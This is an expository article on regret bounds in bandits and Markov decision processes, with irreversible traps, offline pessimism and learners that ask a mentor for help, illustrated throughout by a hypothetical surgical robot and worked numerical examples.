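# Regret guarantees for agents that defer to a mentor or ask for help

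## Regret, traps and mentors: the terms needed

In learning theory, regret is the reward a learner loses, compared with a reference policy, while it is still learning what to do. A regret guarantee is a theorem that bounds this loss. Many learning algorithms have one, and nearly all of these guarantees depend on the learner trying every option often enough to find the best one. This is harmless if the learner can recover from any mistake, but the method fails when a single mistake can be permanent. A smaller body of work looks for guarantees that hold in such cases, mostly by giving the learner someone to ask for help.

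*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a human doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over in tricky situations. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) also names surgery as a task in which fatal errors during training are unacceptable, if no simulator is faithful enough to train in. A manufacturer who wanted to guarantee a surgical robot with a surgeon on call would have to make three promises, any one of which is easy to keep alone. The robot must do patients hardly any harm that the surgeon would have avoided, starting with the first patient. It must also do the work well, since a robot that declines every case is perfectly safe. And it must call the surgeon less and less often, or the hospital gains nothing by owning it.

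### Reward, horizon and regret

At each time step the robot observes a state, which is all the information it has to act on, such as a scan, a blood pressure and the position of its instruments. It then takes an action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or after every history of states and actions. A reward, usually a number between 0 and 1, scores the step. The patient's responses are random, and sometimes the learner's choices are too, so the theorems are about expected reward, the average over this randomness. A problem with only one state is called a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines. Each action is then an "arm", and the learner only has to find the arm with the highest expected reward.

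The horizon, T, is the number of steps over which the learner's performance is measured. Some papers instead let time run forever and use a discount factor γ (gamma), a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and a reward 69 steps away counts for about half. Letting γ approach 1 lengthens the effective horizon, so it corresponds to letting T grow.

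Regret over the horizon is then

Regret(T) = expected total reward of the reference policy − expected total reward of the learner.

The reference policy is often the best possible one, but work on asking for help often uses the helper's policy instead. The helper may be mediocre, so zero regret means only that the learner did as well as the helper, and a learner that does better has negative regret. How regret grows with T matters most.

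| Horizon T | Regret T/10 | Per step | Regret √T | Per step | Regret 1/T^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per step approaches zero. This is the usual formal meaning of "the algorithm learns". Regret of √T is sublinear, whereas a learner with regret T/10 loses an average of a tenth of a unit per step however long it runs.

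The √T column should still worry the hospital, because the total keeps rising. A regret of 1,000 units over a million steps is a fine result if each unit is a lost hour of operating time, but a scandalous one if each unit is a patient maimed by the robot. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore let the reward at each step be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm, large or small. They require subconstant regret, shown in the last column, where the total goes to zero as T grows. Harm already done does not shrink during a run, but the expected total is smaller for longer horizons, because a robot set up for a million steps is made more careful at every step than one set up for ten thousand.

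### Traps

In a bandit, the arm a learner pulls does not affect the situation it faces next. In surgery the choice of action does, so the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Each action in an MDP earns a reward and moves the learner to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

A trap is a state from which the learner can never make up lost reward. Kosoy's example has two states. In the first, action *a* earns 1 and changes nothing, while action *b* moves the learner to the second state, where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. A learner that tries *b* at step 10 loses about 990 units of reward if the number of steps T is 1,000, and about 999,990 if T is a million, so a single experiment makes its regret linear in T.

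Many theorems exclude traps by assuming that the learner can always get from any state to any other, or that someone resets the environment at regular intervals. An MDP in which some states may be unreachable from others is called a multichain MDP.

The definition of regret can also hide traps, and this is easier to miss. If regret compares the learner with the reference policy only in the states the learner visits, a learner that enters Kosoy's second state adds no further regret, because every action there earns 0 and the reference policy would do no better. In their work on MDPs, Plaut and colleagues avoid this by running the learner and the reference separately from the same starting state. The reference stays in the good state, and the learner's regret keeps growing.

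### Mentors and queries

A mentor is a person or trusted policy whose action the learner can ask for, and a query is one such request. Kosoy calls the mentor an "advisor" and the query "delegation", and the advisor acts in the learner's place. In Plaut and colleagues' version, the mentor shows what they would do and the learner then acts, which is much the same because the learner can copy the mentor. Their learner never observes rewards, which is realistic because hospital staff, for example, can see whether a disaster happened but not how probable it was.

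A learner that queries its mentor at every step matches the mentor but never becomes independent, while one that never queries has no help avoiding the traps. These theorems therefore bound both the regret and the number of queries, and each should be sublinear in the number of steps, T. If the number of queries grows like T^(3/4), the robot asks about 1,000 times in 10,000 steps, or one step in ten, and about 31,600 times in a million steps, or one step in 32.

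### How rich is the set of possible mentors?

To ask less over time, the robot must infer from old answers what the surgeon would do now. The usual assumption is that her policy belongs to a policy class, a set of policies that the robot knows in advance. (To know that a wrong guess is not too harmful, the robot also needs an assumption about similar states, called local generalization, which a later section explains.) A larger class is more likely to contain her policy but is harder to learn from. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) defines two numbers that measure how rich a class is.

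A simple class shows the difference. The robot reads the stiffness of a piece of tissue on a scale from 0 to 1 and must either cut it or leave it. The surgeon cuts when the reading is at or above a threshold the robot does not know. The class contains every such threshold rule.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of states that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules can label one reading, such as 0.4, as either cut or leave. They can label two readings, such as 0.4 and 0.7, in only three of the four possible ways, because no threshold rule cuts at 0.4 and leaves at 0.7. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, which makes them one of the simplest classes.

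The Littlestone dimension, named after Nick Littlestone, lets the next state depend on the previous answers. It is defined using a tree with a state at each fork and the two possible correct actions as its branches. The dimension is the greatest depth at which every path from root to tip has some policy in the class that agrees with all the answers along it. For thresholds, the state at the root can be 0.5. If the answer is "cut", the threshold is at or below 0.5, and the next state is 0.25. If the answer is "leave", the next state is 0.75. Some interval of possible thresholds always remains, so the tree can be arbitrarily deep and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

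This matters because the theorems often allow for an adversary, an imaginary opponent who picks the states and the mentor so as to make the learner look as bad as possible. Against threshold rules the adversary just walks down the tree:

| Round | Reading | Robot | Surgeon | Threshold must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | cut | leave | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | leave | cut | 0.5 and 0.75 |
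| 3 | 0.625 | leave | cut | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | cut | leave | 0.5625 and 0.625 |

The robot is wrong every time, although a surgeon with a threshold of 0.6 would have given these answers. After T rounds the robot has made T mistakes, and the best threshold rule has made none. Randomising does not solve the problem. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary who picks each answer by tossing a coin and moves the next state half as far as before. Any learner then makes T/2 mistakes on average, and some threshold still fits all the answers.

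Littlestone proved in 1988 that if a class has finite Littlestone dimension d, a learner that sees the right answer after each round can limit its total mistakes to d over any horizon. When the states instead come independently from one fixed distribution, a finite VC dimension is enough for sublinear regret, and thresholds are easy to learn. Most natural classes, like thresholds, have infinite Littlestone dimension. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) gives neural networks as another example and notes that people often read infinite Littlestone dimension as an impossibility result.

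### Smooth states

By round 50, the halving adversary is placing readings less than a millionth of a billionth apart, too close for any instrument to distinguish. Smoothness prevents this by letting the adversary choose only the distribution from which the state is randomly drawn, and that distribution must not be too concentrated. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) requires that, for every set of states, the probability of drawing a state in that set is at most 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. When σ (sigma) equals 1, the adversary must use the uniform distribution itself. As σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears. Other papers replace the uniform distribution with another fixed baseline.

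Suppose σ is 0.01 and the robot always guesses that the threshold is in the middle of the interval where it could still lie. Each mistake then at least halves that interval. After 20 mistakes the interval is less than one millionth wide, and the adversary can make the next reading fall inside it with a probability of at most about one in 10,000. The robot makes no mistakes on readings outside the interval, because it already knows the answer there. Over a million steps, the same reasoning gives fewer than 28 expected mistakes, whereas the unrestricted adversary could force a million.

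Haghtalab and colleagues proved the general result that, against smooth states, a finite VC dimension is enough for sublinear regret, even if the adversary adapts to everything the learner does. However, Block and colleagues showed that if the learner does not know the baseline, an adversary with σ = 0.001 can force an average of 500 mistakes in the first 1,000 rounds on plain thresholds. Blanchard and colleagues later gave algorithms that work without knowing the baseline, at a worse rate. They also proved that for every class of finite VC dimension to be learnable, the adversary's chance of hitting a set must shrink to zero along with the set's baseline probability, though not necessarily in proportion. The theorems assume such a condition, and whether a hospital's patients satisfy it is an empirical question.

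### Reading a bound

Most of these results are worst-case bounds on expected regret. A worst-case bound holds for every environment and every mentor that meet the assumptions, so the hospital doesn't need to know which it has. If the assumptions fail, the bound no longer applies. Even when they hold, the bound can be far above the usual regret. Haghtalab and colleagues give the example of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for planning problems that takes exponential time on contrived inputs but runs quickly in practice.

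"Expected" regret is an average over chance. It is 1 for a robot that loses one unit in every hospital, and also for one that loses nothing in 99 hospitals and 100 units in the hundredth. This is a serious weakness when harm is irreparable, because the average can hide a rare, large loss. Subconstant regret reduces the problem. If the expected total harm is 0.01 units, and harm cannot be negative, the chance of a whole unit of harm is at most 1 percent.

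Regret is O(√T) if it is at most C·√T for some constant C, and Ω(√T) if it is at least c·√T for some constant c > 0. Θ(√T) means both. A tilde over the O means that logarithmic factors are also dropped, and o(T) means sublinear in T. The constant C may be enormous. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret against any policy can never exceed T, so a bound of 1,000·√T is uninformative for the hospital until T passes a million. At 500 operations a year, counting each as one step, that takes 2,000 years. Chen and colleagues make the same complaint about much of the older theory of reinforcement learning, whose sharp guarantees held only above an enormous sample size.

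The exponent can also make a sublinear bound weak. Plaut and colleagues bound both regret and queries by terms that grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. They call these bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. With n = 10 and a million steps, the formula gives about 534,000 queries, before multiplying by C.

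## A bandit in which every mistake can be made good

In a bandit, a pull changes only the score. Suppose the surgical robot can close a wound with either of two sutures. One holds at the first attempt with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, but the robot does not know which is which. The robot earns 1 if the suture holds. If it fails, the robot earns 0 and replaces it, which takes a few minutes and does no lasting harm. The horizon is 10,000 operations.

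Always pulling the better arm would earn 6,000 on average and always pulling the worse arm 5,000, so the largest possible regret is 1,000. Each pull of the worse arm earns 0.1 less on average than a pull of the better arm, so a learner's regret is 0.1 times the expected number of times it pulls the worse arm.

The problem is hard because the learner sees a reward only for the arm it pulls. Suppose it tries each arm once and from then on pulls whichever has the higher average. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the worse arm succeeds on its trial and the better arm fails. The better arm's average is then 0, while the worse arm's average stays above 0 because of its one success, so the learner never tries the better arm again. This case alone adds about 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 to the expected regret, and that amount grows in proportion to T.

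### Try both, then commit

The simplest fix is to try each arm more often before choosing. In this method, called explore-then-commit, the learner pulls each arm m times, then pulls the arm with the higher average reward for the rest of the run. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) traces the method to a 1952 paper by the statistician Herbert Robbins.

To choose m, we need to know how often the trials mislead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, answers this for rewards between 0 and 1. The average of n independent rewards exceeds its true mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²), and falls short by ε or more with at most the same probability. In a difference between two averages of m rewards each, the noise of both counts, and the bound becomes exp(−mε²). The worse arm can lead after the trials only if the difference is wrong by at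 least the whole gap of 0.1, so the learner commits to the wrong arm with probability at most exp(−0.01m). The trials themselves waste m pulls on the worse arm. Together,

Regret ≤ 0.1m + 1,000 × exp(−0.01m).

| Trials of each arm | Cost of the trials | Bound on the cost of a wrong choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 607 | 612 |
| 200 | 20 | 135 | 155 |
| 460 | 46 | 10 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 100 |

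The total is smallest at m = ln(TΔ²)/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the arms. Here that is ln(100)/0.01, or about 460 trials of each arm, for a regret of at most about 56. The true regret is about 47, because the true chance of a wrong choice after 460 trials is about 0.1%, below the 1% bound from Hoeffding's inequality.

The formula for m depends on the gap, which the learner does not know. With about 275 trials of each arm, the same bound stays at or below 275 for every possible gap, which is roughly the best worst-case bound that a fixed number of trials can give. This worst-case bound grows like T^(2/3). *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* gives T^(2/3) as the regret of explore-then-commit in general, compared with √T for the best algorithms. At a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

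### Optimism

A better learner decides as it goes how much more testing each arm deserves. Tze Leung Lai and Robbins introduced the idea in 1985, and the usual name for it is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner gives each arm the highest mean that its results still make plausible, and pulls the arm for which this figure is highest. The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) does this with a bonus. For rewards between 0 and 1, one version pulls the arm with the largest value of

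average reward so far + √(ln T / n),

where n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. An arm without any pulls goes first. After 10 pulls the bonus is 0.96, which makes almost any arm worth another look. After 1,000 pulls it is below 0.1. An arm therefore gets pulled either because it has paid well or because the learner knows little about it, and in the second case the pull reduces the ignorance.

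The proof that this works has three steps.

1. The bonus is nearly always large enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n pulls misses its mean by more than √(ln T / n) in a given direction with probability at most 1/T². The proof needs the better arm's average not to be too low and the worse arm's not to be too high, for each of up to T values of n. The chance of any failure is then at most 2T/T² = 2/T, or 0.0002.
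2. If there is no failure, the learner soon stops pulling the worse arm. The better arm's index (its average plus bonus) is at least 0.6. The worse arm's index is at most 0.5 plus twice its bonus. The learner can prefer the worse arm only while 2√(ln T / n) is at least 0.1, that is, while n is at most 4 ln T / 0.1², or about 3,684.
3. Those pulls cost 0.1 each, about 368 in all. A failure costs at most 1,000 and has probability 0.0002, which adds 0.2.

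The regret is thus at most about 369. In general, the bound is 4 ln T/Δ for each inferior arm, plus a small constant, and the learner does not need to know Δ to achieve it. This bound is huge when the gap is tiny, but regret also cannot exceed ΔT, because each mistake loses only Δ on average. The two bounds are equal, at about 607, when the gap is about 0.06. So for two arms the regret is at most about 2√(T ln T) for any gap.

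Chen and colleagues prove bounds of the same form, 10 ln(T²/δ) summed over 1/Δ for each inferior arm, and 8√(KT ln(T²/δ)) for any K arms, where δ is a small failure probability. Their constants are for normally distributed noise with variance 1, four times the largest variance that a reward of 0 or 1 can have. In the suture problem their first bound is at least 1,842, which is more than the 1,000 that the worst possible learner loses. Their theorem is correct and, for this problem at this horizon, empty. (Their proof also applies the tail bound at the actual pull count, as if that count were fixed, although it depends on the results. Step 1 avoids this by covering every possible count.)

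Even 369 overstates the usual regret. In a typical run both averages lie near their means, and the two indices are equal when the worse arm has been pulled about 535 times and the better arm the other 9,465. The regret is then about 54, close to what explore-then-commit achieved when it was given the gap in advance.

### What no learner can avoid

Could a cleverer rule do much better? There are two answers, depending on whether the problem is fixed.

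If an adversary can choose the problem after seeing the horizon T, then every learner has regret of at least a constant times √(KT) on some problem with K arms. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives √(KT) as the optimal rate, and UCB reaches it up to a logarithmic factor, which later algorithms remove. The adversary gives every arm a 0.5 probability of reward, except one arm whose probability is higher by about √(K/T). With two arms and 10,000 pulls, that gap is 0.014. Even if the learner splits its pulls equally, its estimate of the difference between the arms has a standard error of 0.01 at the end of the run, about as large as the gap. The learner therefore remains unsure which arm is better throughout the run, and its regret is some fraction of 10,000 × 0.014 = 141.

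The adversary needs a smaller gap for every longer horizon. With the sutures, the gap stays at 0.1, and regret can grow much more slowly than √T. Lai and Robbins found exactly how slowly. Call a learner consistent if its regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every bandit problem. This excludes a learner that always pulls the left-hand arm, which has zero regret whenever the left-hand arm happens to be better. In the long run, any consistent learner must pull the worse arm at least about

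ln T / KL(0.5, 0.6)

times on average. KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how quickly results from one distribution rule out another. Here it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204. Since ln 10,000 is 9.21, the figure is about 450 pulls and a regret of 45. (The theorem is about the limit of large T, so 450 is a guide to what happens at 10,000 and not a strict minimum.)

The reason is that the learner must also do well if the arm that looks worse is in fact better. Suppose half of n pulls have succeeded. That record is exp(0.0204n) times less likely if the arm's success rate is 0.6 than if it is 0.5. A learner that always gave up on an arm after 200 such pulls would do fine with these sutures. But in a hospital where the second suture holds slightly more than 60% of the time, it would discard the best arm with some fixed probability however long the horizon, so its regret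 would be linear. So the longer the horizon, the more evidence the learner must require before giving up on an arm. The likelihood factor reaches 10,000, the horizon here, at about 450 pulls.

### If one pull in a hundred were ruinous

The upper and lower bounds both apply to a setting where a failed suture incurs a loss of 1 and the next operation starts afresh. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) lists a news site choosing headlines and a shop choosing prices among the standard examples, and a headline that nobody clicks does no damage to the next one. The book also says that the original application was the design of ethical medical trials, where it is less obvious that a mistake does no damage to what follows.

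Now suppose that each use of the worse suture also carries a 1% chance of an infection that closes the hospital for good. A learner that uses it 450 times has about a 1% chance (0.99^450) of keeping the hospital open. Explore-then-commit alternates between the sutures, so it has an even chance of having closed the hospital after 69 uses of the worse one, at about step 138 of 10,000. The regret against always using the safe suture rises from about 47 to about 5,800, out of a possible 6,000.

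The required number of pulls of the worse arm grows like ln T, so the chance of survival shrinks as the horizon T grows, like a power of T (here roughly 1/√T). At a million operations the learner needs about 677 such pulls and survives about one time in 900. In the ordinary bandit, by contrast, a longer horizon lowers the average loss per step.

An infection that has a 1% chance and has not yet happened does not affect the average rewards, so the learner gets no warning from them. The theorems don't help either, because they all assume that a pull does no harm after it ends. More generally, Kosoy points out that learners that keep exploring, and have guarantees for a broad range of environments that reset, eventually enter every trap they encounter. The next section shows that no learner working alone can avoid this problem in sequential environments with traps.

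### Choosing from a fixed record

A hospital that cannot run experiments can still learn from its files. In this setting, called offline learning, the learner receives a fixed record of past pulls and chooses an arm without testing any. Suppose the files show that a familiar suture held in 58% of 1,000 uses and a new one held in both of its two uses.

The new suture has the higher average, but a suture that holds half the time would also hold in both of two attempts one time in four. Hoeffding's inequality again gives the plausible range for each mean. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a margin of √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n)) on either side of the average, so that all the ranges contain their true means with probability at least 1 − δ. With two arms and δ = 0.05, the margins are as follows.

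| Suture | Uses | Average | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| New | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −0.05 | 2.05 |

UCB picks the new suture. The lower-confidence-bound rule (LCB) picks the arm with the highest lower bound, which here is the familiar suture. LCB is pessimistic because it treats each arm as if it were as bad as the past data plausibly allow.

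The same short argument justifies optimism online and pessimism offline. Assume every arm's true mean lies within its confidence range. Under UCB, the best arm's mean is at most its upper bound, which is at most the chosen arm's upper bound, which is at most the chosen arm's mean plus twice its margin. The loss is therefore at most twice the chosen arm's margin. This works well online, because choosing an arm shrinks its margin and so lowers the bound on the loss from choosing it again. Offline, the margins never shrink, and UCB favors arms with wide ones.

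Under LCB, the chosen arm's mean is at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of any other arm, which is at least that arm's mean minus twice its margin. So for every arm in the record,

mean of LCB's choice ≥ mean of that arm − 2 × margin of that arm.

The bound on LCB's loss depends only on how well the record covers the comparison arm. LCB's choice is at most 0.09 worse than the familiar suture. Compared with the new suture, the formula allows a loss of 2.1, which is no guarantee. If the new suture holds 90% of the time, LCB loses about 0.3 per operation for as long as the hospital uses LCB, and the theorem allows this.

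Rashidinejad and colleagues summarise coverage with a coefficient C, which for a bandit arm is 1 divided by its share of the pulls in the distribution that produced the record. An arm with half the pulls has C = 2. With a record of N pulls, LCB loses at most about √(C/N) relative to that arm, ignoring constants and logarithms, and does not need C as an input. They also show that without the margin, picking the arm with the highest average can lose almost 0.3 per pull on records of any length from 500 pulls up, even if the best arm accounts for nine-tenths of the pulls. This happens because a rarely tried arm can always have a high average by chance.

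Pessimism is a poor rule for a learner that can still experiment. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) analyses a learner that starts with a record of past pulls and then applies LCB, a pessimistic rule, for T further rounds. If the record contains no pulls of the best arm, LCB may never try it, and the worst-case regret is T, the largest possible.

### From one choice to many

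In a Markov decision process, a learner also needs to know where its actions lead. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, by Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang (2021), extends pessimism to this case. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, their method uses the standard calculation of the future reward expected from each action in each state, but subtracts a penalty at every stage. The penalty is large for actions that the record rarely contains. The resulting policy avoids states and actions with little evidence, even if their true value is high.

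The guarantee has the same form in Chen and colleagues' version, where the total loss is at most twice the penalties that the comparison policy would incur along its own path. Coverage now means that the record contains every state-action pair the policy visits, and C becomes the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the record. If the policy ever visits a pair that is missing from the record, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

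Older theorems required the record to cover every policy the learner might consider. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows how demanding this is, using a tree-shaped environment where each sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps there are more than a million paths, and on any record the coefficient for the worst-covered path is at least as large as the number of paths. A pessimistic learner only needs the record to cover one good path well.

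LCB suits records left by competent people. If a robot learns from files that contain only a surgeon's own decisions, the files cover her policy perfectly by definition (C = 1). Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in this case, when each decision is separate but depends on the patient's state, LCB loses about S/N per decision, where S is the number of possible states and N is the number of recorded decisions. With 100 states and 10,000 recorded decisions, that is about 0.01 before constants and logarithms. They compare this to imitation learning, in which the learner copies the recorded decisions.

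Copying can even do better than LCB in a bandit where the best arm is expected to have more than half the pulls. Choosing the most-pulled arm and ignoring the rewards then fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in N, whereas LCB's bound shrinks only like 1/√N. If the expected share is two-thirds and the record has 200 pulls, the probability of failure is below one in 100,000. But if the expected share is less than half, copying can fail completely. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of LCB's margin achieves the best rate in both cases. With two or more states, however, LCB does achieve the best rate across the whole range.

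### Is pessimism the right rule?

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) challenged the impression that theory favored pessimism over other approaches. It compared LCB, UCB and the greedy rule, which picks the arm with the highest average, in bandits with a fixed number of recorded pulls for each arm. In the worst case all three are equally good, up to a logarithmic factor. Each loses on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of pulls of the least-tried arm. An adversary can make that arm either the best or the worst, and two pulls are too few for any rule to determine which.

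Researchers usually separate learners that tie in the worst case by comparing them on each problem individually. This works online, where some algorithms meet the Lai–Robbins bound on every problem, but Xiao and colleagues prove that it cannot work offline. One offline rule might pick the first of two arms unless the second leads by a clear margin. It is very rarely wrong when the first arm is better, but wrong much more often when the second is. A mirror-image rule favours the second arm. Both rules have worst-case regret within a constant factor of the best possible, but no single rule can match both on every problem. On some problem, its regret exceeds that of the rule favouring the better arm by a factor that grows without limit as the record lengthens. Online, a learner that favoured the wrong arm would gather more data and recover.

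Whether LCB or UCB is the better choice depends on which records a learner is likely to be given. LCB does well if the record covers at least one good arm, and UCB does well if it covers every arm worse than some good one, because the remaining arms are then all at least that good. In simulations with 100 arms, LCB did best when the person who made the record mostly pulled the best arm, or even the tenth best, and UCB did best when that person neglected the good arms and spread their pulls over the bad ones. If the well-covered arms are a random half of ten, Xiao and colleagues' bound for LCB is better than their bound for UCB in at least 251 of 252 cases. With only two arms, each bound is equally likely to be the better one.

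They also give a criterion that weights each problem by how hard it is to estimate the value of the best arm. By this criterion, LCB is nearly optimal and the other two rules are not. The criterion comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it gives little weight to LCB's failures on exactly the problems where the data cover the best arm poorly. Still, it is sensible for a hospital, because surgeons' records cover good options far more often than they cover only bad ones.

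A hospital has a second reason to prefer LCB, which regret tends to obscure. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that guarding against low reward and guarding against high regret can lead to different choices. In the suture example, the familiar suture's mean is between 0.53 and 0.63, and the new one's could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Always using the familiar suture risks a regret of up to 0.47 per operation if the new one turns out to be perfect. Using the new suture in a random 43% of operations cuts the worst-case regret to 0.27, but if the new suture never holds, 43% of patients get a useless one. Regret counts a missed improvement and an added failure as equal losses, which is reasonable only if both can be made good.

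### Where offline theory stands

For problems small enough to list every state and action, the main question has an answer. Chen and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues with finding how many samples offline learning needs when the record covers one good policy, at every level of accuracy. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise calls the question "now settled". With S states and discount factor γ, the number is about

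S × C / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

where ε is the acceptable loss in total reward. A pessimistic algorithm achieves this, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. The cost is still large. With 100 states, C = 2 and γ = 0.99, the total reward can be at most 100, and learning a policy within 1 of the best takes about 200 million samples before constants. The hospital also cannot work out C from its files, because C depends on the best policy, which it does not know. So it can run the algorithm, but the files alone will not tell it how good the result is.

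Larger problems need further assumptions. When there are too many states to list, the learner estimates values with a restricted set of functions, and the theorems in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* typically require this set to be rich enough to represent every intermediate step of the calculation. Learning is also harder when records score only the final outcome, as in hospital files, which often show whether the patient recovered but don't score each cut. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* finds that learning from such records may be statistically intractable when the outcome is not a simple sum of rewards for each step.

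## Two environments no learner can tell apart: the Heaven-or-Hell problem

An offline learner has only the data it is given, while a learner that acts can collect its own evidence. Collecting evidence is enough to bring the average loss per step down to zero in a bandit, but not in an MDP with traps, as an example with a single decision proves.

A robot faces two doors. Its first step takes it through one of them and earns nothing. Every later step earns 1 in the room behind one door and 0 in the room behind the other, and neither room has an exit. The good room is on the left in one environment and on the right in the other. The robot knows all of this except which environment it is in. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

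### The proof

Let p be the probability that the learner takes the left door. The learner has seen nothing that differs between the twins, so p is the same in both. The best policy earns T − 1 in both environments. If the good room is on the left, the learner misses it with probability 1 − p, and its regret is (1 − p)(T − 1). If the good room is on the right, its regret is p(T − 1). The two regrets add up to T − 1, so the larger is at least (T − 1)/2.

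With T = 10,000, every learner therefore has expected regret of at least 4,999.5 in one of the twins. A learner that chooses by coin toss has exactly that expected regret in both. A learner that always goes left has no regret in one twin and 9,999 in the other.

In the bandit, an adversary needs a tiny gap between the arms to keep the learner unsure. Here one step reveals which environment the learner is in, but by then it can no longer use that information, so more computing power or better statistics would not help. The bound also holds for any larger class that contains both environments, such as all MDPs. A theorem that seems to guarantee sublinear regret in every MDP must therefore exclude one of the two by assumption or define regret differently.

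Heaven can be an ordinary state. In Kosoy's example of a trap, it is the job the agent already has. The twin environment swaps actions *a* and *b*, and the same calculation gives a regret of about T/2 in one of the two.

### When the robot already has a good action

It might seem that the robot is only in trouble because it knows nothing. Suppose instead that it has a familiar technique that earns 0.5 per operation. An untried technique either earns 1 every time or causes an accident that closes the hospital for good. As long as the robot uses the familiar technique, the two environments look identical. The only thing it can choose is when to try the new one, if ever. For a horizon of 10,000, the regrets are:

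| First use of the new technique | Regret if it is a trap | Regret if it is better |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Step 2,501 | 3,750 | 1,250 |
| Step 5,001 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Never | 0 | 5,000 |

The two regrets in each row add up to T/2, because waiting lowers the regret in one environment by as much as it raises it in the other. The regrets of a learner that picks its moment at random also add up to T/2, so at least one of them is T/4 or more, which is 2,500 here.

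Most hospitals would readily choose the last row. That choice has no regret relative to the familiar technique, so the impossibility no longer applies. It applies again if the hospital also wants a guarantee that it will find the better technique if there is one.

### What a prior changes

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. Suppose the designers set the probability that the new technique is a trap at 1 in 100. Trying it at once then has an average regret of 0.01 × 5,000 = 50, while never trying it has an average regret of 0.99 × 5,000 = 4,950. With this prior, the robot has a clear best choice, which it did not have in the worst-case analysis.

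A prior over the two environments does not make the regret sublinear. If q is the prior probability of a trap, the lowest possible average regret is T/2 times the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is proportional to T unless the designers are certain. Waiting does not improve the robot's estimate, because nothing it sees before the first attempt is evidence about whether the technique is a trap. (If laboratory tests gave such evidence, the two environments would no longer be indistinguishable before that attempt.) If the technique is a trap, the robot that tried it at once still has a regret of 5,000.

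If N environments are equally likely, the regret in any one of them is at most N times the average, because regret against the best policy cannot be negative. Kosoy uses this to turn a bound under a uniform prior into a worst-case bound. The method doesn't help with the two Heaven-or-Hell environments, because their average regret is already linear.

### Resets

If someone returns the robot to the two doors every 100 steps, its total regret is at most 99 over any horizon. It can lose those 99 units only in the first episode, after which it knows which door to take.

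The robot loses one episode for each mistake it needs to learn from. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study a learner that does not know which actions are permissible. Any forbidden action sends it to an absorbing "cemetery" state, so they argue that the setting must be episodic. In their model, d numbers describe each combination of state and action, and after every attempt the learner sees exactly how far the action was from the limit. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below (H/4) × (d − 1) once there are at least d − 1 episodes of H steps. A simple optimistic algorithm has regret of at most d × H. With H = 100 and d = 51, that algorithm's worst-case regret is between 1,250 and 5,100 for any number of episodes from 50 up.

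This is an excellent result for a robot that learns to stack boxes. In surgery, each episode would be a patient. The mathematics still applies, because the robot's task resets with each new patient, but up to 51 patients may have died by the time the robot has learned the rules.

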